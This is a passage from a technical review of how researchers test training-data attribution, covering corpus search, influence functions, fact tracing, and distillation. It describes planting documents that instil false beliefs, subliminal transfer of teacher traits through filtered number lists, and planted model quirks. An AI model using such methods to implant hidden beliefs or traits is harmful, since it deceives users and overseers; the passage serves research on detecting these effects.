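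## Checking attribution methods against searchable pretraining corpora

Xiao and Aranguri could test their rankings by retraining because they were studying a single DPO run. Pretraining a large model even once is expensive, so researchers attributing behavior to pretraining data need a cheaper test. They can search the published corpus to find whether a text occurred, how often and in which documents, and then compare these documents with the ones that an attribution method ranks highest.

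### Finding a phrase in trillions of tokens

Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long. Infini-gram, a search engine released in 2024, avoids this with a suffix array. A suffix is everything from one position in a text to its end. "The cat saw the dog" has five suffixes, listed here in alphabetical order:

| Place in the list | Suffix | Starts at word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat saw the dog | 2 |
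| 2 | dog | 5 |
| 3 | saw the dog | 3 |
| 4 | the cat saw the dog | 1 |
| 5 | the dog | 4 |

The suffixes that begin with "the" are next to each other, at places 4 and 5, so the word occurs twice. To find them, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the word, and repeats. For a corpus with trillions of tokens, this takes about 40 steps.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used infini-gram to match a model's responses with its training data. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the system searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, from pretraining through post-training. It works in five steps:

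1. **Find the longest matches.** From each token in the response, the system finds the longest sequence that occurs word for word in the training data. One search per token is enough. For example, "the cow" would fall between places 4 and 5 in the list above, and comparing it with those two neighbors shows that only "the" matches. The system discards matches that lie inside longer ones, continue past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half.
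2. **Keep the unusual ones.** It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest results, which tend to be long and contain rare words. It keeps about one match for every 20 tokens in the response.
3. **Retrieve documents.** It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, picking them at random if there are more.
4. **Merge.** It combines overlapping matches, as well as excerpts from the same document.
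5. **Rank the documents.** It uses BM25, a standard search formula that favors documents sharing many of the query's rarer words. The query here is the user's prompt plus the response.

In tests on 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took about 4.5 seconds.

### What a match leaves open

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the response or as evidence that it is true. In one of their examples, OLMo solved a competition problem that required counting the ways to choose 4 items from 10. Its calculation, which ends in 210, also appears word for word in the post-training data. OLMo may have memorized that line, but a model that had learned the formula could easily write the same one.

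Many of the documents aren't closely related to the conversation either. GPT-4o rated the top-ranked document as relevant in 63% of conversations.

Word-for-word search also misses copies with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and other identifiers. It measured mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of scores that are 1 when the correct source comes first, ½ when it comes second, ⅓ when it comes third, and so on. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed identifier. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its MRR was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of another search method, because each new name broke up the match.

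### Counting how often a name occurs

Researchers can also use an open corpus to study how the frequency of a name affects a model's answers. Ai2's *Olmo and equivalent facts* (2025) gives the example of the footballer Diego Maradona and his less famous brother, Raúl. A model may accept that Diego has a sibling named Raúl but reject the same fact when Raúl's name comes first.

He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, tested this on thousands of true facts from a public database. They counted the names in Dolma, an 11-terabyte corpus from Ai2, using a compressed index similar in purpose to infini-gram's. Looking up 100 names took 20 minutes, compared with 20 hours for an ordinary text search. They called a name common if it occurred at least 100,000 times. The table shows how often OLMo 2 32B answered "yes" when asked about pairs of a common name and a rare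 one, which occurred at most 1,000 times:

| Relationship | Common name first | Rare name first |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Siblings | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| Twinned towns | 17.6% | 11.0% |
| Shared border | 14.7% | 14.1% |

The difference was statistically significant for every relationship except shared borders. When both names were common, their order made no significant difference for any of the four.

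The cause of this effect is less clear. He and colleagues suggest that common names appear more often as the subject of a sentence, so the model sees that order more often in training. They counted only how often each name occurred, although the corpus also allows researchers to count the order of names within sentences. They also tested only true statements, so the model may simply be more likely to answer "yes" when a question starts with a familiar name. Testing false statements about the same people would help rule this out. Ai2 describes the finding as a mechanism behind some hallucinations, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

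The counts also come from Dolma 1.7, whereas Liu and colleagues list a different dataset, olmo-mix-1124, as OLMo 2's pretraining data. The mismatch probably matters little for such broad frequency bands. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, whose training data is private, mostly showed the same pattern, so the Dolma counts seem to roughly measure how common a name is in web text generally. Wikidata counts would have been a poor substitute, since their rank correlation with the Dolma counts was only 0.26.

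### Estimating influence from gradients

Many attribution methods are based on influence functions, which use the model itself, unlike searches and counts. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, by Grosse, Bae and colleagues, says that influence functions aim to estimate how the model's weights, and therefore its outputs, would change if a given text were added to the training set.

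Let m be the training text and q a query, such as a question together with the model's answer. The estimated change in the loss on q is:

change in L(q) ≈ −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(m)

The gradient ∇L(m) measures how the loss on m changes as each weight changes, and ∇L(q) measures the same thing for the query q. H is the curvature of the total training loss, which measures how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

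Suppose a model has one weight, the gradients are 0.2 for m and 0.3 for q, and the curvature is 4. Adding m moves the weight by −0.2/4 = −0.05. This changes the loss on q by 0.3 × −0.05 = −0.015, so training on m makes the answer slightly more likely. If the curvature were 8, the rest of the training data would constrain the weight more, and the effect would be half as large.

In a real model, H has a row and a column for every weight. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its part of H has about 280 trillion entries. EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, makes the calculation feasible by treating each layer separately. It replaces the layer's part of H with the Kronecker product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, one based on the layer's inputs and the other on the gradients at its outputs. The two matrices have about 34 million entries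 in total, and the inverse of their Kronecker product can be computed by inverting each matrix separately. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature along each direction that the two matrices define.

Even with the exact H, the formula would only describe small changes near the finished model. It also assumes that the loss has reached a minimum, but developers stop training large language models before that point. The result is therefore closer to the effect of training a little more on m now than to the effect of leaving m out from the start. If a model learned a fact early in training from hundreds of web pages, its gradient on that fact may be tiny by the end, and it's possible that none of those pages will stand out.

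### Stating a fact and influencing the answer

Facts seem well suited to testing attribution methods because a tester can look up which documents state them. Such tests are called fact tracing. *TRAK* (2023) describes an early benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, in which researchers fine-tune a model on short abstracts and use only the facts it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. An attribution method then has to find the abstracts that express each fact. The change from wrong to right is good evidence that the model learned the fact from the abstracts, but it doesn't show which ones.

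Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, extended fact tracing to a full pretraining corpus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two passes through C4, which contains 365 million web passages and 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, is a version of the influence formula. It compresses each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers, corrects for curvature and scales all gradients to the same magnitude so that long passages don't dominate the results. The compressed gradients for C4 still take up 87 terabytes.

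The team tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, using prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country". They scored the retrieved passages in two ways:

- **Whether they state the fact.** A language model judged whether each passage supported it, and the team calculated MRR from the highest-ranked passage that did.
- **Whether they influence the answer.** The team took the finished model, trained it for one more step on a single retrieved passage, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged this over the top ten passages.

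They compared TrackStar with BM25, which uses only the words in the text, and with Gecko, which searches for passages with a similar meaning. They also ran the test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences that already had labels for the facts they state:

| Method | C4: MRR | C4: rise in probability (points) | Wikipedia: MRR | Wikipedia: rise in probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83 | 0.592 | 0.41 |
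| Gecko | 0.636 | 0.54 | 0.620 | 0.31 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 | 0.365 | 0.90 |
| Sentences labeled as stating the fact | – | – | – | 0.52 |

The text searches were much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more. Even the sentences labeled as correct raised it less than TrackStar's passages did. Which method is better therefore depends on whether the tester scores passages by whether they state the fact or by how much they raise the probability of the answer.

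Neither key measures what caused the model to learn the fact. The one-step test favors TrackStar, because a training step moves the weights along a gradient, and TrackStar selects passages whose gradients match the query's. The test also measures a passage's effect on a model that has already finished training, so a passage that taught the model a fact early on may show little effect. Chang and colleagues chose this test because repeated pretraining was too expensive.

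An attribution method's score also depends heavily on the number of candidates. The method introduced in *TRAK* had an MRR of 0.401 when the candidates for each fact were the correct sentences and 300 wrong ones. With all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, its MRR was 0.001. A high score on a small benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a real corpus.

Some of the passages TrackStar retrieved seem to support an answer without stating it. For a prompt about Alemayehu Shumye's death in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from the name. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Other results look like mistakes, such as a page about a comics and gaming podcast for a prompt about Cadillac's founding in Detroit.

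The overlap between the two keys increased with model size and amount of training, so larger models may rely more on passages that state a fact outright. This may not apply to reasoning. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traced the answers that models with 7 and 35 billion parameters gave to three kinds of simple mathematical problem, and emphasized documents that show how to carry out a procedure, which can help with a problem without containing its answer.

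### Tracing abilities to kinds of document

Searching for documents that state the answer doesn't help explain a broad ability such as social reasoning. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) applied TrackStar to Olmo 3 7B but averaged the scores over categories of documents, because scores for individual documents were too noisy. They divided Olmo 3's pretraining corpus into 576 combinations of 24 topics and 24 formats and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each, for a total of 5.68 million documents out of about 1.26 billion.

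They estimated the influence of each category on four benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about people's feelings and intentions, ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, and two parts of MMLU test knowledge of the social sciences and of STEM subjects. SocialIQA's pattern of influence across the categories had a correlation of at most 0.22 with any other benchmark's, while correlations among the other three were as high as 0.86. Literature and social life influenced SocialIQA positively and the other three benchmarks negatively. Technical documentation was the strongest format for those three.

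The most extreme category was customer-support text about literature, which scored 16 standard deviations above the average for SocialIQA. Each score is an average per document, and the largest category is over 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so a small category can score high and still contribute little to the model overall.

To test the estimates, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents while trying to preserve its other abilities. For each topic, they compared the effect of unlearning the most influential documents with that of unlearning random documents on the same topic. According to HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara*, the project's data page, they used the top 200 documents and random sets five times as large. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost with the influential documents:

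| Benchmark | Extra loss of accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The method clearly passed only on SocialIQA. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning random documents hurt performance slightly more than unlearning the documents the method selected. Unlearning is also a fairly easy test for a gradient method to pass, because pushing the weights away from documents whose gradients match a benchmark's should hurt performance on that benchmark, whether or not the model originally learned the ability from those documents.

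The August 2026 version of the paper adds two other models with open data, Comma 7B and DCLM 7B. Unlearning had selective effects on both, but the map of influential categories differed between corpora, so a tester can't use the Olmo 3 map as ground truth for another model.

The models that Magnusson and colleagues trained with and without Reddit could provide a more independent check. If conversational text supports social reasoning, the models without Reddit should do worse on SocialIQA. Both sets of models are smaller than Olmo 3 and were trained on an older corpus, but there are three seeds of each, and the comparison doesn't depend on gradients.

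### Planted facts with exact labels

Researchers can get exact labels by adding the relevant documents themselves. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, did this in two of their benchmark's three tasks. They point out that earlier fact-tracing tests favored text search, because the documents labeled as correct shared so many words with the question. For their own test, they replaced names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google in place of Microsoft. The documents then taught a consistent false fact and had fewer words in common with the query. The table shows the share of the relevant documents that each method ranked in its top 50:

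| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31% | 24% | 31% |
| Similarity of activations | 38% | 55% | 63% |
| Similarity of gradients | 49% | 58% | 63% |
| EK-FAC | 47% | 49% | Too expensive |

In this test, the gradient methods beat BM25 even at finding relevant documents, the opposite of what Chang and colleagues found. The two tests differ in model, corpus and number of candidates, but the replaced names probably explain much of the difference in results. On the largest model, comparing activations worked as well as comparing gradients, which takes more computation.

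The second task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Jiao and colleagues ran it with and without added distractors, such as safe refusals of toxic requests. They scored each method with a measure that summarizes precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. With distractors, the score for activation similarity on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.99 to 0.59, and the score for EK-FAC on Pythia 1B fell from 0.57 to 0.31. The score for WildGuard, a classifier for unsafe text, barely changed (0.83 to 0.82). The attribution methods had mostly confused examples that contained the same kind of request but opposite responses. The labels were exact in both versions, so exact labels alone don't make a test realistic.

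Researchers can also plant documents in a model whose training record is public. One released version of Olmo 3 7B was pretrained on about 160 million more tokens, 4.9% of them from planted documents. These included 8,000 documents for each of two false beliefs, including the claim about baking cakes at 450°F, and 1,500 paraphrases of 500 GSM8K test problems. The other tokens were ordinary text from Olmo 3's corpus. The model expressed the two false beliefs 65% and 82.5% of the time, up from 5%, but the GSM8K paraphrases didn't raise its test scores.

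The cake documents make a good positive control. They are about 3% of the documents in the mix, so a method that fills its top ten with them is doing far better than chance. But a text search for cakes and 450°F would presumably find them too, so a tester should run BM25 for comparison. The GSM8K paraphrases had no visible effect on the benchmark, but a method that ranked them highly for a mathematics answer would still score well if the answer key simply listed planted documents.

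A natural corpus is a harder and more realistic test than planted documents, but some of its labels will be wrong.

### Causes that a search misses

Testers can use a language model to recognize paraphrases of a fact, but it makes mistakes. Chang and colleagues checked 100 passages their model had marked as stating a fact and 100 it had marked as not stating it. The model was wrong about 13% of the first group and 11% of the second. If an attribution method returned 70 passages marked as not stating the fact, about 8 of them would probably state it.

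**Near-duplicates.** In the fact-tracing test, an average of 2.5 Wikipedia sentences are labeled correct for each fact. If a method finds an unlabeled sentence that says the same thing, the test counts it as an error. A tester can reduce this problem by grouping near-duplicates and giving credit for any member of a group, but grouping doesn't solve the problem of redundant causes.

Some of the facts are ambiguous too. The model's answer for the location of Victoria Park was the United Kingdom, while the answer key listed Australia, and both countries have parks with that name. Of the answers scored as wrong against the key, 28.5% had a supporting passage among TrackStar's top results, and many of these answers were legitimate alternatives.

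**Facts never stated outright.** The passage about the Dutch poet's birthplace is a plausible cause of the model's answer about his language, but a search for documents stating that he spoke Dutch would miss it. Under the key, this passage and the podcast page would be equally wrong. To tell them apart, a tester could continue pretraining two copies of the model on the same text, except that one copy's text would change the poet's birthplace from Amsterdam to Lisbon. If that copy became more likely than the other to name Portuguese as his language, passages about his birthplace can influence the answer. The tester could run the same kind of experiment on the podcast page. The effect is likely to be small, so detecting it would require several seeds.

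## Students distilled from a known teacher

Searching for relevant documents helps little when a model learns something from text that never states it. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, so testers can run the teacher and measure its opinions, habits and refusals. The student may have acquired any of these traits, even if no reader could find them in the training text.

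### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an extreme case, which they called subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the main experiment, which has three steps:

1. **Create a teacher.** The researchers instruct a chat model to have a preference ("You love cats") and ask it to continue lists of numbers.
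2. **Filter the data.** They discard any response that refers to the preference.
3. **Train a student.** They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same chat model on the remaining lists, without the instruction.

When asked for its favorite animal, the student then names cats more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with code and written reasoning, and with teachers they had fine-tuned to have the preference. Preferences transferred reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in Qwen 2.5 7B. They mostly failed to transfer when teacher and student came from different base models.

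The numbers don't seem to contain a readable clue, such as extra nines because cats supposedly have nine lives. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) recounts that language models Cloud and colleagues asked to inspect the data couldn't identify the trait, and that shuffling the numbers within each response destroyed the effect. Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. If the link between cats and numbers were meaningful, noise should have weakened it, so the link is probably an accident of the particular model's weights.

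The researchers planted the teacher's love of cats, so only its transmission to the student is natural. This is a difficult test for attribution methods because the student's preference came from number lists that never mention it. The correct answer is unusually clear at the level of the dataset, and it can also be narrowed to individual tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the transfer to a few "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different numbers. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the effect, so a tester could check whether a method ranks them highly.

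### Why one small step moves the student toward the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem for a simplified case in which teacher and student start from identical weights, the teacher has changed only slightly, and the student takes one small gradient step to imitate the teacher's outputs. The inputs can be unrelated to the trait.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the argument. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs used for distillation respond to small changes in each weight. Then:

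teacher's outputs − student's outputs ≈ JΔ

student's step ∝ JᵀJΔ

The inner product of two changes is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. For the teacher's change and the student's step, it is proportional to:

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, and it points partly toward that change whenever the change affects the outputs. If the teacher acquired its trait in one gradient step, Δ is the direction that reduces the loss on that trait fastest, so the student's step reduces this loss too. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a similar result for a student that never sees the correct label.

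Suppose the teacher's two weights changed by 0.3 and 0.1, and the output is the first weight minus the second. The output rises by 0.2. To imitate this, the student raises its first weight and lowers its second by the same amount, in the direction (0.2, −0.2). The inner product of the teacher's change with this direction is 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is positive even though the student's second weight moved opposite to the teacher's. If another of the teacher's new habits depended only on the second weight, the student would have moved away from that habit. The guarantee therefore covers the objective the teacher trained on, and a tester can't extend it to everything else about the teacher.

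The student and teacher need to start from the same weights. Otherwise, their outputs respond differently to changes in their weights, so the matrices on the two sides of the product differ and the result can be negative.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied distillation over many steps, as happens in practice, using small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned to classify digits, and a student with the same starting weights learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Across 100 seeds, the students then classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. The imitation step and the step that would improve digit classification pointed in slightly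 similar directions 78% of the time. Removing the shared component cut accuracy to 10% without affecting how well the student imitated the teacher.

Zhang and Chen found two limits on transfer in similar small networks. It weakened once the teacher had moved far from the starting point it shared with the student, and it depended on which outputs the student imitated. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then had students copy only its outputs for digits. A small fully connected student picked up 41% of the confusion, while convolutional networks, a type designed for images, picked up almost none.

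### Which traits transfer

The theorem doesn't quite fit the cat experiment, because an instruction changes the teacher's behavior without changing its weights. Blank and colleagues instead explain the transfer by the average shift that the instruction causes in the teacher's activations, known as a steering vector. When they added this shift to an uninstructed model, students trained on number lists from that model also acquired the preference. When they kept the instruction but removed the shift, almost nothing transferred. The students had learned a similar shift, and undoing it removed more than half of the preference.

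This makes transfer partly predictable. Across 16 animals, the more strongly a steering vector could produce a preference in the original model, the more the student tended to acquire it (a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen 2.5 7B). Steering never produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't learn one either. Before training a student, a tester could use steering to decide which of the teacher's traits to include in the ground truth.

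*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the training setup also affects whether a student picks up its teacher's preference. LoRA's rank sets the size of the small matrices it trains. At baseline, Qwen 2.5 7B named wolves in 8.9% of responses. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the student named them in 21% of responses at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. For cats, the effect was strongest at rank 8. Training all the weights removed the effect, and small changes in context could also remove it. A student trained and tested with a system prompt naming it ChatGPT chose wolves 98% of the time, but only 1% of the time when tested with Qwen's own system prompt.

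Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. But calling the effect in general an "artifact" may be too strong, because all the digit networks' weights were trained, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes the models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably.

Failed transfers are also hard to interpret. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 8B students learned to name the teacher's animal almost every time. The results may differ because Hadley and Gultepe trained on 30,000 number lists per animal, three times as many as Nief and colleagues, and searched for good training settings. Nief and colleagues also report that results depend more on the seed used to generate the numbers than on the training seed. A tester should therefore generate several datasets from the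 same teacher, because retraining on one dataset would miss most of the variation.

Even a successful transfer may not match the teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, told teachers that they preferred a certain color, animal or city, then measured how much the student's probability of naming each of 30 options rose. After training on data from a teacher that preferred emerald, a student's probability of naming green could rise more than its probability of naming emerald. In 678 of 900 cases (75%), some other option gained more than the teacher's own. If the gains were random, this would happen in 29 of 30 cases (97%), so the teacher's option came first more often than chance would predict. The gains also tended to go to related options. An answer key that accepts only "emerald" would count a correct report of "green" as a false alarm.

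### What DeepSeek-R1's students inherited

Public distilled models allow tests on teacher traits that nobody planted for research. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained six students, four based on Qwen models and two on Llama models, on about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1. Subliminal learning probably played little part because R1 doesn't share the students' starting weights, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can transfer between models when the training prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

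The students inherited some of R1's skill but little of its censorship of subjects that are politically sensitive in China. DeepSeek reported that they performed about as well as GPT-4o and o1-mini on mathematics and coding tests. To study the censorship, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 typically skipped its reasoning and gave a stock pro-government answer or a refusal. The students gave such responses, with or without reasoning first, on only 0.15% to 0.30% of the prompts.

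The researchers had selected prompts that R1 censors, which exaggerates the contrast, but probably not by much. On a fresh set of questions about 96 sensitive subjects, R1 censored more than 90% of the questions for 86 of the subjects.

While choosing models to test in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) similarly observed that the 70B Llama student stated falsehoods on censored subjects much less often than R1 did. They suggest this may be because Llama itself is uncensored.

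That may be part of the explanation, but in Naseh and colleagues' data, the Qwen students censored only slightly more than the Llama students, even though Qwen's developer also trains its models to censor these subjects. Another possibility is that the 800,000 examples included few sensitive questions. DeepSeek hasn't released these examples, so nobody outside the company can check.

Naseh and colleagues showed that censorship can transfer through ordinary distillation. They fine-tuned a Qwen chat model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 95.5% of 200 new prompts about Taiwan, or 82% when trained with only ten censored answers. This is a useful positive control, but the 30 answers made up about 3% of the data. The same share of DeepSeek's dataset would be more than 20,000 examples, so a few dozen censored answers might have had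 no visible effect there.

Other studies of the same students found much more censorship. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) reports that the 1.5B and 7B Qwen students refused 25% and 32% of sensitive prompts, respectively, and skipped their reasoning on 60% and 75%. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) also describes refusals with cut-off reasoning in a 70B version of R1, presumably the Llama student. The studies used different prompts and different definitions of censorship, but it isn't clear whether this explains a roughly hundredfold gap. Until someone tests all these models with the same prompts and scoring, the claim that the students didn't inherit R1's censorship is too uncertain to use as ground truth, and it is safer to say that they censor less than R1.

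A trait that does transfer may also be harder to find in the student than in the teacher. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) distilled 96 students from teachers with planted quirks, such as mentioning submarines in military conversations. To avoid subliminal learning, they built each student from a different starting model than its teacher, so the students learned the quirks from responses that displayed them. Interpretability methods were generally much less successful on the students than on the teachers, even though the researchers had tried to match how often each student and its teacher showed the quirk.

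### Identifying the teacher

When the teacher is known, a method can be tested on whether it identifies that teacher. This test is much better specified than asking what the student inherited, because it has only one correct answer. Methods usually compare the student with a list of candidate teachers. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) picks the candidate whose outputs agree best with the student's. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that shared phrases were unreliable evidence of the teacher, but that students did copy their teachers' typical sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

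Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier model from the same line, ideally the one it started from. Each candidate teacher writes responses to a set of prompts, and its score is the average of:

starting model's loss on the response − student's loss on the response

Suppose the starting model's loss is 1.3 on teacher A's text and 0.8 on teacher B's, and the student's losses after training are 0.9 and 0.7. Training reduced the loss by 0.4 on A's text and by only 0.1 on B's, so A is more likely to be the teacher. The student's loss is lower on B's text because that text was already easier to predict before training.

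The researchers tested this on 19 students they had distilled from three teachers. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates every time. The student's loss alone identified the teacher for fewer than a third of one teacher's students and for none of the other two teachers' students. In one test, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. The method also picked R1 from ten candidates for all six of DeepSeek's students and for s1.1-32B, which other researchers had distilled from R1.

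The method's accuracy fell to zero for R1's students when the candidates' text included only final answers and no reasoning. When the true teacher might not be on the list, the method also needs a threshold for deciding that no candidate matches. The threshold that worked best on the researchers' own students was right in 85.5% of those cases, but in only 53.6% of cases involving the public models.

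Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model whose teachers, if any, are undisclosed. R1 ranked clearly ahead of the other candidate teachers. This result is evidence about QwQ-32B, but it can't be used as ground truth for testing other methods, because it comes from the same kind of method being tested.

A model may resemble a teacher without having been distilled from it. OpenAI's o1 uses unusual Unicode characters more often than most models. When Rawat and colleagues replaced these characters in o1's text with plain codes, the loss of four students distilled from o1 rose by 0.057 to 0.073 relative to their starting models. By the same measure, the loss of Google's Gemma 3 12B chat model rose by 0.037, although the team didn't expect it to have been distilled from o1.

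### The comparison an answer key needs

The teacher's traits narrow down what a student might have inherited, but they don't determine which ones the student will acquire, and the student may also behave in ways the teacher normally doesn't. R1 normally skips its reasoning only when it censors an answer, but the models that Naseh and colleagues trained on its censored answers sometimes skipped reasoning on ordinary science questions too.

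A trait that teacher and student share could also come from similar pretraining data, or from fine-tuning that would have brought it out regardless of who wrote the examples, as happened with most of the habits Rosser and Lee studied.

To separate these explanations, a tester needs at least four models: the student, its teacher, the student's own starting model, and a second student with the same starting model but a different teacher. Both students should train on responses to the same prompts. In these made-up examples, each figure is the share of responses that show some habit:

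| Starting model | Student | Its teacher | Student of another teacher | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 70% | 12% | The student inherited the habit from its teacher |
| 55% | 60% | 70% | 56% | The student already had most of it |
| 10% | 60% | 70% | 58% | Both teachers taught it, or fine-tuning brought it out |
| 10% | 12% | 70% | 11% | The habit didn't transfer |

For the third row, the tester should also measure the other teacher. If that teacher rarely shows the habit, fine-tuning on these prompts probably brought it out.

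The two students need to differ more than students from repeated runs with the same teacher, which generates new responses for each run. Rawat and colleagues nearly used this design when they distilled three teachers into each of four starting models, using the same two sets of prompts. The starting models for DeepSeek's students are public, but a tester would have to train the comparison students without access to DeepSeek's prompts.

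Many chat models also learn from several teachers. When the data record which teacher wrote each response, a tester can measure the influence of a group of teachers by removing their responses and retraining, as Xiao and Aranguri did with OLMo 2.

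## Public models with incomplete training records

Ai2 recorded which model wrote each response in its preference data, but most people who publish a model record far less. Companies, students and hobbyists have put millions of models on public hubs for their own purposes. Testing a method on these models is a kind of field observation, because the tester takes them as they are and has to piece together their history. A large part of their appeal is that nobody designed them to be easy to interpret. But some have a clear change to the weights with unclear effects, and others have well-measured behavior but secret training.

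### Fine-tunes on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest public repository of machine learning models. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has agreed to buy it, puts the number of models at more than 3 million in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), up from the 2 million that Hugging Face (2026) reported for 2025. Not all of these are language models, and many are modified copies of other models. Uploaders can declare the parent, the model they started from, and what they did to it:

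- **Fine-tune:** they trained it further on new data.
- **Adapter:** they trained a small set of extra weights, as in LoRA.
- **Quantization:** they stored its weights at lower precision to save memory.
- **Merge:** they combined the weights of two or more models.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these declarations to build family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. The tree for one of IBM's Granite 3.1 models had 147 members over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantizations. Some other trees were nearly 40 generations deep.

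The largest model families are now much bigger. Alibaba's Qwen models had 151,448 derivatives, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. In the first seven months of 2026, 180 to 210 new ones appeared each day, or about 40,000 over that period. *The ATOM Report* (2026) also uses Hugging Face data to track which models people fine-tune. But declared links between models are incomplete, and Laufer and colleagues point out that many related models have no logged relationship.

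### What model cards leave out

A model's main documentation is its model card, a page where the uploader can describe its training, uses and risks. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models, with a median length of 238 words. A derivative model's card was on average about half as long as the card of the model it was derived from, and about 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

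Automatically generated text can be useful to a tester, since software may log settings more reliably than a person would. But it can't show what the data was if the uploader didn't describe it. The most common dataset name in the snapshot was "imagefolder", which is a generic label for loading a folder of images and doesn't identify the images.

Estimates of the share of models without a model card range from 33%, in the study by Laufer and colleagues, to over 60%. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) gives the share as over 50% in one place and over 60% in another. The higher figure may come from an earlier study of more than 800,000 models, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024). It found that at least 36% had no card, and that about 60% had either no card or one with no useful information about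 the model's origins.

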